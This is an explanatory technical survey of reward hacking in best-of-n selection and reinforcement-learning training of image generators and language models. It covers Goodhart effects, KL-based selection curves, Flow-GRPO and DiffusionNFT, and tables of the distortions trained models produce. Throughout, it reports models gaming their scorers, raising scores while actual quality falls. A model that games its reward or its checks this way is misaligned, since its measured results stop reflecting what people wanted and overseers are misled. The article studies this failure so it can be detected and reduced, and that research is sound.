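With a high enough threshold, the selected outputs are on average no better than unselected ones, because a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. If quality is normally distributed, about one output in a billion is six standard deviations above average. If errors of that size occur once in 10,000 outputs, almost every output with such a score got it through error.

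Kwa and colleagues also proved the opposite result for errors whose tails fall off very fast, such as normally distributed errors. In that case, if quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected outputs grows without bound as the threshold rises. Both results assume that error and quality are independent, but the researchers say real scorers seem to violate this assumption.

Their tests on text scorers found little sign of heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model for chatbots, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 passages from a Llama model. Scorers with a fixed range, such as VQAScore, which is a probability, avoid the strict form of this problem.

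#### Errors at the top of the scale

A fixed range doesn't help if the highest-scoring images are the wrong ones. The scorer described earlier orders about 98% of random pairs correctly but wildly overrates a texture found in one image in 100. If it scores every other image perfectly and the textured images are of average quality, it picks the best of $n$ candidates when none has the texture, and an average one otherwise. The expected gain is therefore $0.99^n\, m_n$.

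| Images per prompt | Chance that the kept image has the texture | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.82 |
| 9 | 9% | 1.36 |
| 23 | 21% | 1.53 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 |

Quality peaks at about 23 images and then declines, while the score keeps rising. If the texture makes an image worse than average, a large enough $n$ leaves the developer worse off than with no selection.

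Gao and colleagues call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. The scorer learned a relation that held among ordinary outputs, but selecting for high scores leads to outputs where that relation weakens or reverses.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem with keeping the highest-scoring output to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. The paper lists four ways quality can respond to stronger selection: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When quality increases with the score up to some point and decreases beyond it, the average quality of the kept output changes direction at most once as the number of candidates $n$ grows. A developer in that situation who sees human ratings start to fall therefore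 has no reason to expect a larger $n$ to reverse the decline.

### Measuring selection strength

To compare selection with other ways of raising a score, researchers measure how far it shifts the generator's outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n selection it has a simple form. Rank all possible images by score, from $u = 0$ for the lowest to $u = 1$ for the highest. A random image is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

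$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Three images give 0.43 nats, nine give 1.31, 64 give 3.17 and 1,000 give 5.91.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the selected distribution can't move further than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the original, however many samples one draws. Image generators almost never produce the same image twice, so the formula should be nearly exact for them if the scorer gives different images different scores. When half of the images pass, a pass/fail check such as GenEval's behaves more like the two-output model, because no further sample can score higher once one has passed.

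### The curves for language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used this measure in experiments on text to study what happens as selection gets stronger. They needed far more judgments than they could buy from people, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller scorers on 90% of them, keeping the rest for testing. They then used a small scorer to select among answers from a GPT-3 model and checked the selected answers with the gold model.

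With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. True quality, as the gold model measured it, rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with 60,000, about 10 nats, and it held.

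The first term of the curve is close to what the normal model predicts. For three to 100 candidates, $m_n$ stays between 1.29 and 1.32 times $d$, so a gain of $r\,m_n$ would be nearly linear in $d$. The second term makes the curve bend downwards. Gao and colleagues interpret the two terms similarly, linking $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart.

Past the peak, quality declines slowly as candidates are added. If quality peaked at 64 candidates per prompt, then under the formula it would return to its starting level at four times the KL divergence, or roughly 900,000 candidates. Someone who generates a handful of images is unlikely to get that far. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ came from text scorers, so they don't show where quality peaks for any image scorer.

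Larger scorers and more training data produced better results and less decline. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing useful. A larger generator gained less from selection, presumably because its answers were already better, but their quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as with a smaller generator.

The gold model is a weak substitute for human raters in one respect, because it always gives the same verdict on the same pair, whereas people disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to simulate this disagreement. Quality still declined when they used a single scorer to select from up to 12,500 answers. They then trained five scorers that differed only in their random starting points and data order, and selected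 answers by the lowest of the five scores. Quality no longer declined. Averaging the five scores didn't prevent the decline when the labels were noisy, since one scorer's large overestimate can still raise the average too much.

The same pattern appears in newer systems. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the performance of ordinary best-of-n selection among language-model answers again rises and then falls as n grows, while a version that lowers the scores of unusual answers keeps improving. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as the number of candidates grows, selection increasingly favours those with overoptimistic scores.

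The robot study also tried a remedy that Khalaf and colleagues recommend, which is to select less greedily. Soft best-of-n draws one of the $n$ candidates at random, with higher scores more likely:

$$P(\text{keep } i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. With 75 candidates, no single $\lambda$ was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error, so the remedy helped only modestly. Finding a good $\lambda$ also requires some measurement of true quality, which the developer was trying to avoid.

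### A test with human ratings

GenAI-Rank, a companion to *GenAI-Bench*, tests selection using human ratings of generated images. It contains 800 prompts drawn at random from the benchmark, each with nine images from DALL-E 3 and nine from SD-XL. Three annotators rated how well each of the 14,400 images matched its prompt on the benchmark's five-point scale, giving 43,200 ratings. Each scorer then chose one image from three or from nine, and *GenAI-Bench* reports the average human rating of the chosen images.

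Randomly chosen images averaged 4.03 for DALL-E 3 and 3.30 for SD-XL. The table shows gains over these averages. The "human oracle" picks the image that the annotators graded highest, and the percentages are each scorer's gain as a share of the oracle's.

| Selector | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oracle | +0.36 | +0.58 | +0.36 | +0.65 |
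| VQAScore | +0.13 (36%) | +0.22 (38%) | +0.13 (36%) | +0.26 (40%) |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | +0.06 (17%) | +0.09 (16%) | +0.04 (11%) | +0.09 (14%) |
| PickScore | +0.06 (17%) | +0.06 (10%) | +0.12 (33%) | +0.17 (26%) |
| ImageReward | +0.05 (14%) | +0.05 (9%) | +0.10 (28%) | +0.14 (22%) |
| HPSv2 | +0.04 (11%) | +0.04 (7%) | +0.09 (25%) | +0.15 (23%) |
| CLIPScore | +0.02 (6%) | −0.02 (−3%) | +0.04 (11%) | +0.07 (11%) |

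These figures can test two predictions of the normal model. The first is that a scorer's share stays the same as $n$ grows. VQAScore's share stays between 36% and 40% for both generators. This implies a correlation of about 0.4 with people's grades among images for the same prompt, which is, as expected, somewhat below its correlation of 0.50 across all of GenAI-Bench.

The other prediction is that gains grow by a factor of 1.75 from three images to nine (the ratio of 1.49 to 0.85, before rounding). The oracle's gain grows by a factor of 1.8 for SD-XL but only 1.6 for DALL-E 3. The likely reason is that many DALL-E 3 images already earn a 5, the top of the scale, and no selector can improve on that. On basic prompts, where DALL-E 3 averages 4.51 without selection, the oracle's gain grows by a factor of less than 1.5.

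For DALL-E 3, PickScore's gain stays at 0.06 when the choice widens from three images to nine, while the model predicts a rise to about 0.11. CLIPScore's small gain turns into a small loss. These results could mean that the scores track grades less closely among the highest-scoring images, but the evidence is weak. The oracle's gains suggest that average grades for one prompt vary by about 0.4 points, so with 800 prompts each gain in the table has a standard error of roughly 0.015. CLIPScore's −0.02 is within the noise, and PickScore's shortfall could be too. Choosing from nine images is also only 1.31 nats of selection, so the experiment would not show a decline that begins at 50 or 100 candidates.

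The preference models struggle mostly with hard prompts. On basic prompts, picking the best of nine images with PickScore gained 0.09 for DALL-E 3, close to VQAScore's 0.11. On advanced prompts, which involve skills such as counting and negation, PickScore gained 0.04 and VQAScore 0.28. GenAI-Bench describes VQAScore as two to three times as effective as the other scorers. That is fair for some rows but too generous for SD-XL, where VQAScore gained about 1.5 times as much as PickScore overall. As in GenAI-Bench's main test, images got no credit for looking good.

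Which scorers do best depends on whether they rank images for the same prompt or compare images across prompts. HPSv2 did worse than the Davidsonian Scene Graph in GenAI-Bench's main test, but it was better at selecting SD-XL images, with a gain of 0.15 compared with 0.09.

Choosing the best of nine SD-XL images could not make up for the weaker generator. The images with the highest VQAScore averaged 3.56, and even the oracle's choices averaged 3.95, slightly below the average for a single random DALL-E 3 image.

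#### The oracle's inflated gain

The oracle looks better than any real selector could be, because it is evaluated on the same grades it uses to choose images. If an annotator grades an image too generously, the oracle is more likely to choose it, and the same generous grade then raises the oracle's score.

This effect can be large. If nine images are equally good and three annotators' grades each err by about half a point, the average of the three grades errs by $0.5/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.29. The highest of nine such averages exceeds the true value by $1.49 \times 0.29$, or 0.43 points, on average. The oracle would show this gain even though no image is better than another. The oracle's reported gain for DALL-E 3 is 0.58.

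Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in a prompt's average grades that comes from real differences between the images. The oracle's true gain is $\rho$ times the reported gain, and a selector that knew the images' real quality would gain $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the reported gain. If $\rho$ were 0.6, the oracle's gain would fall from 0.58 to 0.35, and the best possible gain would be 0.45.

VQAScore is computed without the annotators' grades, so errors in those grades don't inflate its gain of 0.22. If $\rho$ were 0.6, that gain would be 49% of the best possible rather than 38%. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as lower limits. A fairer oracle would choose images by two annotators' grades and measure the result with the third's, which is possible with the individual ratings in GenAI-Rank.

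### Choosing the starting noise

Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over a series of steps. With a fixed prompt and a deterministic procedure, the starting noise determines the whole image. Choosing among $n$ images is therefore the same as choosing among $n$ noises, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) treats this as a search problem, using the scorer to identify good noises. The simplest search, best-of-n, takes a lot of compute. At the paper's setting of 250 network evaluations per image, nine candidates take 2,250.

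Scoring candidates before they are finished can reduce the computation needed. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri et al., 2026) introduces a scorer that takes a one-step generator's internal state as input, so the system doesn't have to turn every candidate into pixels and then encode it again for a vision-language model (VLM). This cut the time for generating and checking by 63.3%. With the same amount of computation, it improved GenEval results by 2.7% over an ordinary VLM scorer, a gain small enough that GenEval's own errors could affect the comparison.

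#### Predicting scores from noise

Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, scored the noise before generating an image. For each of four generators, they made 100,000 images from 5,000 prompts with 20 noises each, and trained small networks to predict an image's HPSv2 score or PickScore from the prompt and noise alone. At generation time, the network ranks 100 random noises and the generator runs only on the one with the highest predicted score. Their most accurate design ranked 100 noises for SDXL in 0.07 seconds on an A100 chip, while generating one image took 6.4 seconds.

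For DreamShaper, a version of SDXL, the average HPSv2 score rose only from 0.3461 to 0.3464, even though the network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the real scores. If the network had ranked noises for the same prompt that well, choosing from 100 would have raised the score by about 1.8 standard deviations. That correlation must therefore come mainly from predicting which prompts tend to score high, which does not help choose a noise.

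Kim and Mills also checked how often a gain on one scorer carried over to others. Using SDXL, 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts and a network trained to predict HPSv2, they compared each selected image with an ordinary one.

| Scorer | Prompts with a higher score, out of 100 | Prompts where HPSv2 rose too |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 58 | 58 |
| HPSv3 | 61 | 43 |
| PickScore | 56 | 41 |
| ImageReward | 43 | 30 |
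| All four | 16 | 16 |

When HPSv2 rose, HPSv3 also rose 74% of the time and PickScore 71%, but ImageReward only 52%. All four rose together for 16 prompts. Chance would produce 50 wins for each scorer, with a standard error of 5, so most of these figures are hard to distinguish from chance. Selecting from 100 finished images by their actual HPSv2 scores would have produced about 99 wins on HPSv2. Under the normal model, 58 wins imply a correlation of only about 0.11 between the network's predictions and HPSv2 across noises for the same prompt.

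Kim and Mills conclude that HPSv2 and PickScore make better targets than ImageReward because gains on them carry over to other scorers more often. But ImageReward's disagreement with the other scorers doesn't necessarily make it wrong. HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore may all favor qualities that ImageReward doesn't, and only people can judge which images are better. Kim and Mills relied on scorers and a few example images. One example is evidence against both ImageReward and PickScore. For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", ImageReward ranked an image with the right number of dogs last, while PickScore preferred one with three.

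#### Adjusting the noise

A more forceful approach repeatedly changes a single starting noise to raise the score. If the scorer and generator are differentiable, a program can calculate which small change raises the score fastest. Otherwise, it tries several variations and moves towards the better ones. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) applies such methods to two fast generators, SDXL-turbo and DMD2, with ImageReward, PickScore, GenEval, an object counter and a text reader as targets. It rounds the counter's output to a whole number, so most small changes to the noise leave the score unchanged, which makes the task harder.

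Adjustment can reach scores that random selection almost never would. Under the normal model, about one image in 3.5 million scores at least five standard deviations above average, while a search that adjusts an image to raise its score may reach that level in far fewer steps. The resulting image can also be unlike anything the generator would ordinarily produce, and scores are least reliable for such images. *MIRA* (2025), which uses 50 rounds of adjustment per image, notes that high-scoring images can drift away from the prompt. It therefore uses win rates against other methods as its main measure, arguing that they reflect human preference more directly than raw scores.

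Few human evaluations cover images generated from selected or adjusted noises, compared with the 43,200 ratings behind GenAI-Rank. The closest case is Mun and colleagues' blind comparison of corrected images, in which volunteers showed no statistically significant preference.

*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) raises the possibility that images found by search could serve as adversarial examples, inputs that a scorer rates incorrectly. It also suggests that a developer could deliberately search for images that expose a scorer's weaknesses, then train a more robust scorer on those images.

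## Training a generator to raise its score

A developer who searches for good starting noise has to repeat the search for every image. Training changes the generator itself, so an ordinary sample scores high without a search. According to *HPSv3++*, reward hacking occurs because training also moves the generator's images away from those the scorer was trained on, while the scorer stays fixed.

### From a score to new weights

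The most direct method is back-propagation. Most scorers are neural networks, and so is a diffusion generator, so the whole path from the generator's weights $\theta$ through the image $x_0$ to the score is one differentiable function. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0, c) = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0} \cdot \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor gives the change to each pixel that would raise the score, and the second gives the effect of each weight on the pixels. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward in 2023, and DRaFT, from the same year, train generators this way. Storing every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so a variant called DRaFT-K follows the gradient through only the last $K$ steps. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets $K$ to 2.

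Back-propagation doesn't work with a scorer that has no useful gradient, such as one that counts objects in whole numbers. It also finds whatever pixel changes raise the score fastest, whether or not a person would see them as improvements. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) suspect that this makes ReFL and DRaFT more prone to reward hacking. In their tests, both methods often produced over-detailed images full of fine-grained noise.

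Reinforcement learning needs only the score. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presented a method called DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision and gives a reward only for the finished image. Each step includes some random noise, so the generator assigns a probability to the step it actually took. The gradient of the expected score $J$ is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

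DDPO trains a generator by making the steps that led to a high-scoring image more probable. It doesn't need gradients from the scorer, so the reward can be an object count or a pass/fail check. DDPO's first experiments used at most 398 prompts. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Pinterest, later applied the same approach to 1.5 million prompts.

### One step of Flow-GRPO

Many recent generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries the image from noise towards a finished picture. The process is deterministic, so there are no step probabilities to adjust. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding random noise at every step and correcting the velocity so that the images at each stage keep the same distribution as in the deterministic process.

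A training step begins with a prompt, for which the generator makes a group of $G$ images. To save time it uses 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40. The scorer rates the finished images, and each rating $r_i$ becomes an "advantage" relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four images score 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. Their mean is 0.295 and their standard deviation is 0.011, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the denoising steps that produced the two higher-scoring images more probable and those that produced the other two less probable. It weights the highest- and lowest-scoring images most heavily.

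Two terms keep the update small. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a step under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. For each step, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The clipping removes any reward for moving $\rho_t$ more than $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction in one round. *PCPO* (Lee and Ye, 2025) used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 in its experiments with this family of methods. The second term is the KL penalty. For a flow model, it grows with the squared difference between the velocity predictions of the model being trained and those of the original generator. After the update, the generator makes a new group of images and the cycle repeats.

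With this method, Liu and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% on rendering text. The GenEval checker supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the 95% can include images that satisfied the detector without matching the prompt. The researchers report very little reward hacking, but their evidence is that four automated quality scores held steady. When they trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, image quality didn't drop, but the images lost their variety, which a scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect.

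Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, dropped the step probabilities altogether. They convert each score $R$ into a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the group's mean, with $Z$ as a scale factor:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{R - \text{mean}}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

They then add noise to the finished images, as in ordinary training, and minimise

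$$r\,\lVert v^{+} - v \rVert^2 + (1 - r)\,\lVert v^{-} - v \rVert^2, \qquad v^{\pm} = v_{\text{old}} \pm \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

where $v$ is the correct velocity for that image, and $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ are the predictions of the new and old generators. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the update rather than a KL penalty. An image with $r = 1$ pulls the generator towards making more like it, and one with $r = 0$ pushes it away. At $r = 0.5$ the pull and push cancel. Low-scoring images turned out to be essential, because training only on the high-scoring ones made the generator collapse.

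DiffusionNFT raised the same Stable Diffusion model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because DiffusionNFT turns off classifier-free guidance, a sampling aid. Faster training saves money, but it presumably also reaches the scorer's weak spots sooner.

### When the scores barely differ

Dividing by the standard deviation means that training can reward a trivial improvement as strongly as a clear one. If the four images in the example had scored 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, their advantages would have been the same, even though the gaps between the scores would have been 30 times as wide.

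*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows that CLIP and HPS-v2.1 tend to give nearly equal scores to different images for the same prompt. If the images are about equally good, most of the difference in their scores is the scorer's error, and dividing by the spread of the scores turns that error into a full-strength training signal.

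*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a run trained on HPSv2 in which the score kept rising while the images collapsed into severe over-saturation at around step 160. A run trained on UnifiedReward, whose scores vary more within a group, went wrong later in training. That fits the explanation, although the two scorers also differ in other ways.

### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared what different scorers do to the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that builds an image token by token, in versions with one billion and seven billion parameters. Their runs of about 3,000 steps used one of four rewards:

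- HPS;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector;
- ORM, the vision-language model tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPS and the detector together.

Each reward mostly improved scores of its own kind. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the score used as the reward, while HPS, the Aesthetic Score (a CLIP-based predictor of visual appeal) and DeQA (a rating of image quality) fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score but lowered the detector and prompt-match scores, and the run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The combined reward gave smaller, steadier gains.

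PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently in any run. PickScore's result is the most informative because, like HPS, it predicts people's choices. If the HPS run had made images that people liked much better, PickScore would probably have risen too.

The images changed in ways that match the rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, even when the reward also included the detector. Training on the detector or on ORM produced plainer, less varied scenes around a central object. Every run produced broken structures, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

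#### Can the scorers see the damage?

To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues scored 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, including the two of the bird and the scissors. A tie counts as half correct in the accuracy column.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
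| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Tossing a coin for each pair would usually give between 87 and 115 correct answers, so HPS did no better than chance. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse than chance, so training on them could encourage flaws. ORM and the detector were right on about three quarters of the pairs in which the two scores differed. But in most pairs the two scores were equal, and a tie does not train the generator to avoid a flaw.

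Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward is a judge for artifacts only. To write its instructions, they had a language model study the judge's mistakes and suggest changes, then kept the versions that best matched the human labels. One resulting instruction is to check lighting, object placement and blending, and to ignore deliberate surrealism. They don't mention a separate set of test images, so the 80% may be somewhat too high.

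#### Better totals, broken objects

Hong and colleagues then trained again with ArtifactReward added to each reward, and had GPT-4o grade the results on WISE. The WISE total gives 70% of the weight to consistency with the prompt, 20% to realism and 10% to aesthetics. T2I-R1, in the last row, is an earlier training method that combines several scorers, including HPS.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
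|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.2783 | | 0.4685 | |
| HPS | 0.3587 | 0.3799 | 0.4514 | 0.4881 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.3293 | 0.3821 | 0.4689 | 0.4935 |
| ORM | 0.3703 | 0.3964 | 0.4852 | 0.5121 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.3787 | 0.4009 | 0.5161 | 0.5225 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.3916 | 0.4040 | 0.5157 | 0.5352 |

Training on each reward raised the small model's total score despite the broken structure. GPT-4o even rated the HPS-trained version more realistic than the original, 0.452 against 0.355. The small model may have started out so weak that training improved many other things, or GPT-4o may have failed to detect the flaws.

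The larger model had less room to improve. HPS training raised its aesthetics grade from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its realism grade from 0.547 to 0.475, and its total grade also fell. Training on the detector did not change the total. At least by GPT-4o's grades, then, the same reward can help a weak generator and harm a stronger one.

Adding ArtifactReward raised every total, mainly by improving realism, which rose from 0.475 to 0.661 for the larger HPS-trained model. It lowered the aesthetics grade whenever the reward included HPS, probably because the images became less saturated. Hong and colleagues did not have people compare the trained generators with the originals. ArtifactReward and GPT-4o are also both vision-language models, so they could miss the same flaws.

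### Two scorers with the same training data

Yang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large twice, once with their own scorer, DiT-Reward, as the reward and once with HPSv3. Both scorers were trained on the same mixture of human choices, and their accuracies on HPDv3 differ by less than a percentage point. Both runs used the same prompts, group size of 16 and KL penalty. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded images generated from 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

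In the DiT-Reward run, the scorer's own average rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still rising after the outside grades had peaked. Because DiT-Reward is a Bradley–Terry model, a six-point lead corresponds to a predicted 99.8% chance that a person would choose the new image, a far larger improvement than the outside grades showed.

| Judge | Original generator | Average over the DiT-Reward run | Average over the HPSv3 run |
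|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.41 | 7.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.53 | 7.02 | 6.61 |

These averages cover 18 checkpoints from step 60 to step 1,080, so they mix good early versions with damaged late ones. Even so, GPT-5 rated the HPSv3 checkpoints, on average, slightly below the untrained generator. Yang and colleagues saw reward hacking in both runs by about step 1,020.

In both runs, faces and objects turned to the front and stiffened, and invented details accumulated. The HPSv3 run also pushed up saturation and contrast, sometimes with impossible colours and shapes. The DiT-Reward run kept the overall structure better, but it tended towards muted colours, added unrequested faces, and followed the prompt less closely late in training. Both scorers learned from the same human choices, so these differences must come largely from their networks. Yang and colleagues suggest that a scorer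 built from an image generator carries more information about structure, and one built from a vision-language model carries more about text.

Pairwise accuracy gave no warning of any of this. The table brings these distortions together with those from other runs.

| Reward | Visible change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Severe over-saturation | *Pref-GRPO* |
| HPSv3 | High saturation and contrast, stiff frontal faces | Yang and colleagues |
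| DiT-Reward | Muted colours, unrequested faces | Yang and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | Unnaturally dark images | *Pref-GRPO* |
| Grounding DINO or ORM | Plain, object-centred scenes | Hong and colleagues |
| ImageReward, with ReFL | Excess detail and fine-grained noise | Zhang and colleagues |
| Aesthetic Score, with DDPO | Blurry images in one uniform style | Lee and Ye |
| PickScore, without a KL penalty | Loss of variety | Liu and colleagues |

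A developer who checks only for garish colours would miss most of these problems. Loss of variety is the easiest to overlook, because each image can look fine on its own and the sameness shows only when someone sees several together.

### Checking one scorer with another

If two scorers have different flaws, the second might reveal when a generator has started to exploit the first. DDPO's developers tried this in 2023 by training on ImageReward and checking the results with the Aesthetic Score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the Aesthetic Score began to drop within 25,000 scored images, though they did not consider the problem severe.

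In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a standard measure called cross-reward generalization. They train a generator on one scorer and treat a continuing decline in its scores on others as a sign of over-optimisation. They suggest that this happens because existing methods reward only the finished image. Their method instead estimates a reward for every denoising step.

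Ba and colleagues show how such a decline develops. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to raise only its CLIP score, and tracked its scores on two preference scorers, HPS and HP, and on ICT, which measures how well the image matches the text.

| Change from the original | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
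| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200, the CLIP score rose with almost no loss on the other scorers. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP rose by less than one percentage point while HP fell by more than three. A developer who checked only ICT would have seen steady progress, because ICT and CLIP measure similar things.

Averages can also hide how many images improve. When Ba and colleagues trained the same generator on HPS, its images scored higher than the original's on HPS for 88.3% of prompts, but on HP for only 41.7% and on CLIP for 37.1%. Only 8.0% of the images improved on all four scorers. About 6.8% would have done so by chance if the four results had been unrelated, so the gain on HPS hardly carried over. Yet the HPS-trained generator had a higher average CLIP score than the original, so its gains on CLIP must have been larger,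 on average, than its losses.

A second scorer may not reflect human preferences well. The Pinterest team used five methods, including its own, to train Stable Diffusion 2 to raise its ImageReward score. People compared images from the team's method with those from each of the others on 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison.

| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|
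| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| The team's reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score but ranked fourth of five in the human evaluation. The rank correlation with the human ranking is 0.30 for ImageReward and only 0.10 for the Aesthetic Score, which none of the methods had trained on. The top method was the same under the Aesthetic Score as in the human ranking, but RAFT came second under that score even though its training had diverged. Five methods are too few for a precise estimate, and the team reimplemented the competing methods. Still, the results suggest that a generator that scores well on a second metric won't necessarily rank well with people.

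Training can also cause harm that scores for single images don't reveal. Training on ImageReward made the generator's pictures of people less diverse in skin tone. A measure of skin-tone imbalance, which is 0 when four skin-tone groups are equally common and 0.87 when every image shows the same one, rose from 0.567 to 0.659. It fell to 0.499 when the Pinterest team trained on ImageReward, skin-tone diversity and object detection together, and the generator kept most of its ImageReward gain.

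### What people preferred

People often do prefer the trained generator. In the Pinterest study, they chose the trained version over the original Stable Diffusion 2 in 80.3% of comparisons. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports a blind test in which the version trained on its scorer had a net advantage of 41.3% over a strong fine-tuned baseline. If that is the share of wins minus the share of losses, as usual, and there were no ties, the trained version won about 71% of the time. The human comparison for VideoReward also found an improvement.

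A real gain can be much smaller than the score suggests, as the selection model predicts for any imperfect scorer. Ba and colleagues' human study makes it possible to estimate how much smaller. Their own method combines several scorers and sets a separate target for each prompt. People preferred it to the original generator 76.3% of the time. They also compared it with generators that had trained on HPS, on HP, or on a weighted mix of all four scorers, using the best checkpoint of each. Under a Bradley–Terry model, these results imply how often each of those generators would beat the original:

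$$\ln\frac{0.763}{0.237} - \ln\frac{0.742}{0.258} \approx 0.11, \qquad \sigma(0.11) \approx 0.53$$

| Trained on | Wins over the original on that score | Ba and colleagues' method preferred to it | Implied human preference over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP | 90.3% | 61.3% | 67% |
| HPS | 88.3% | 74.2% | 53% |
| Weighted mix | | 79.6% | 45% |

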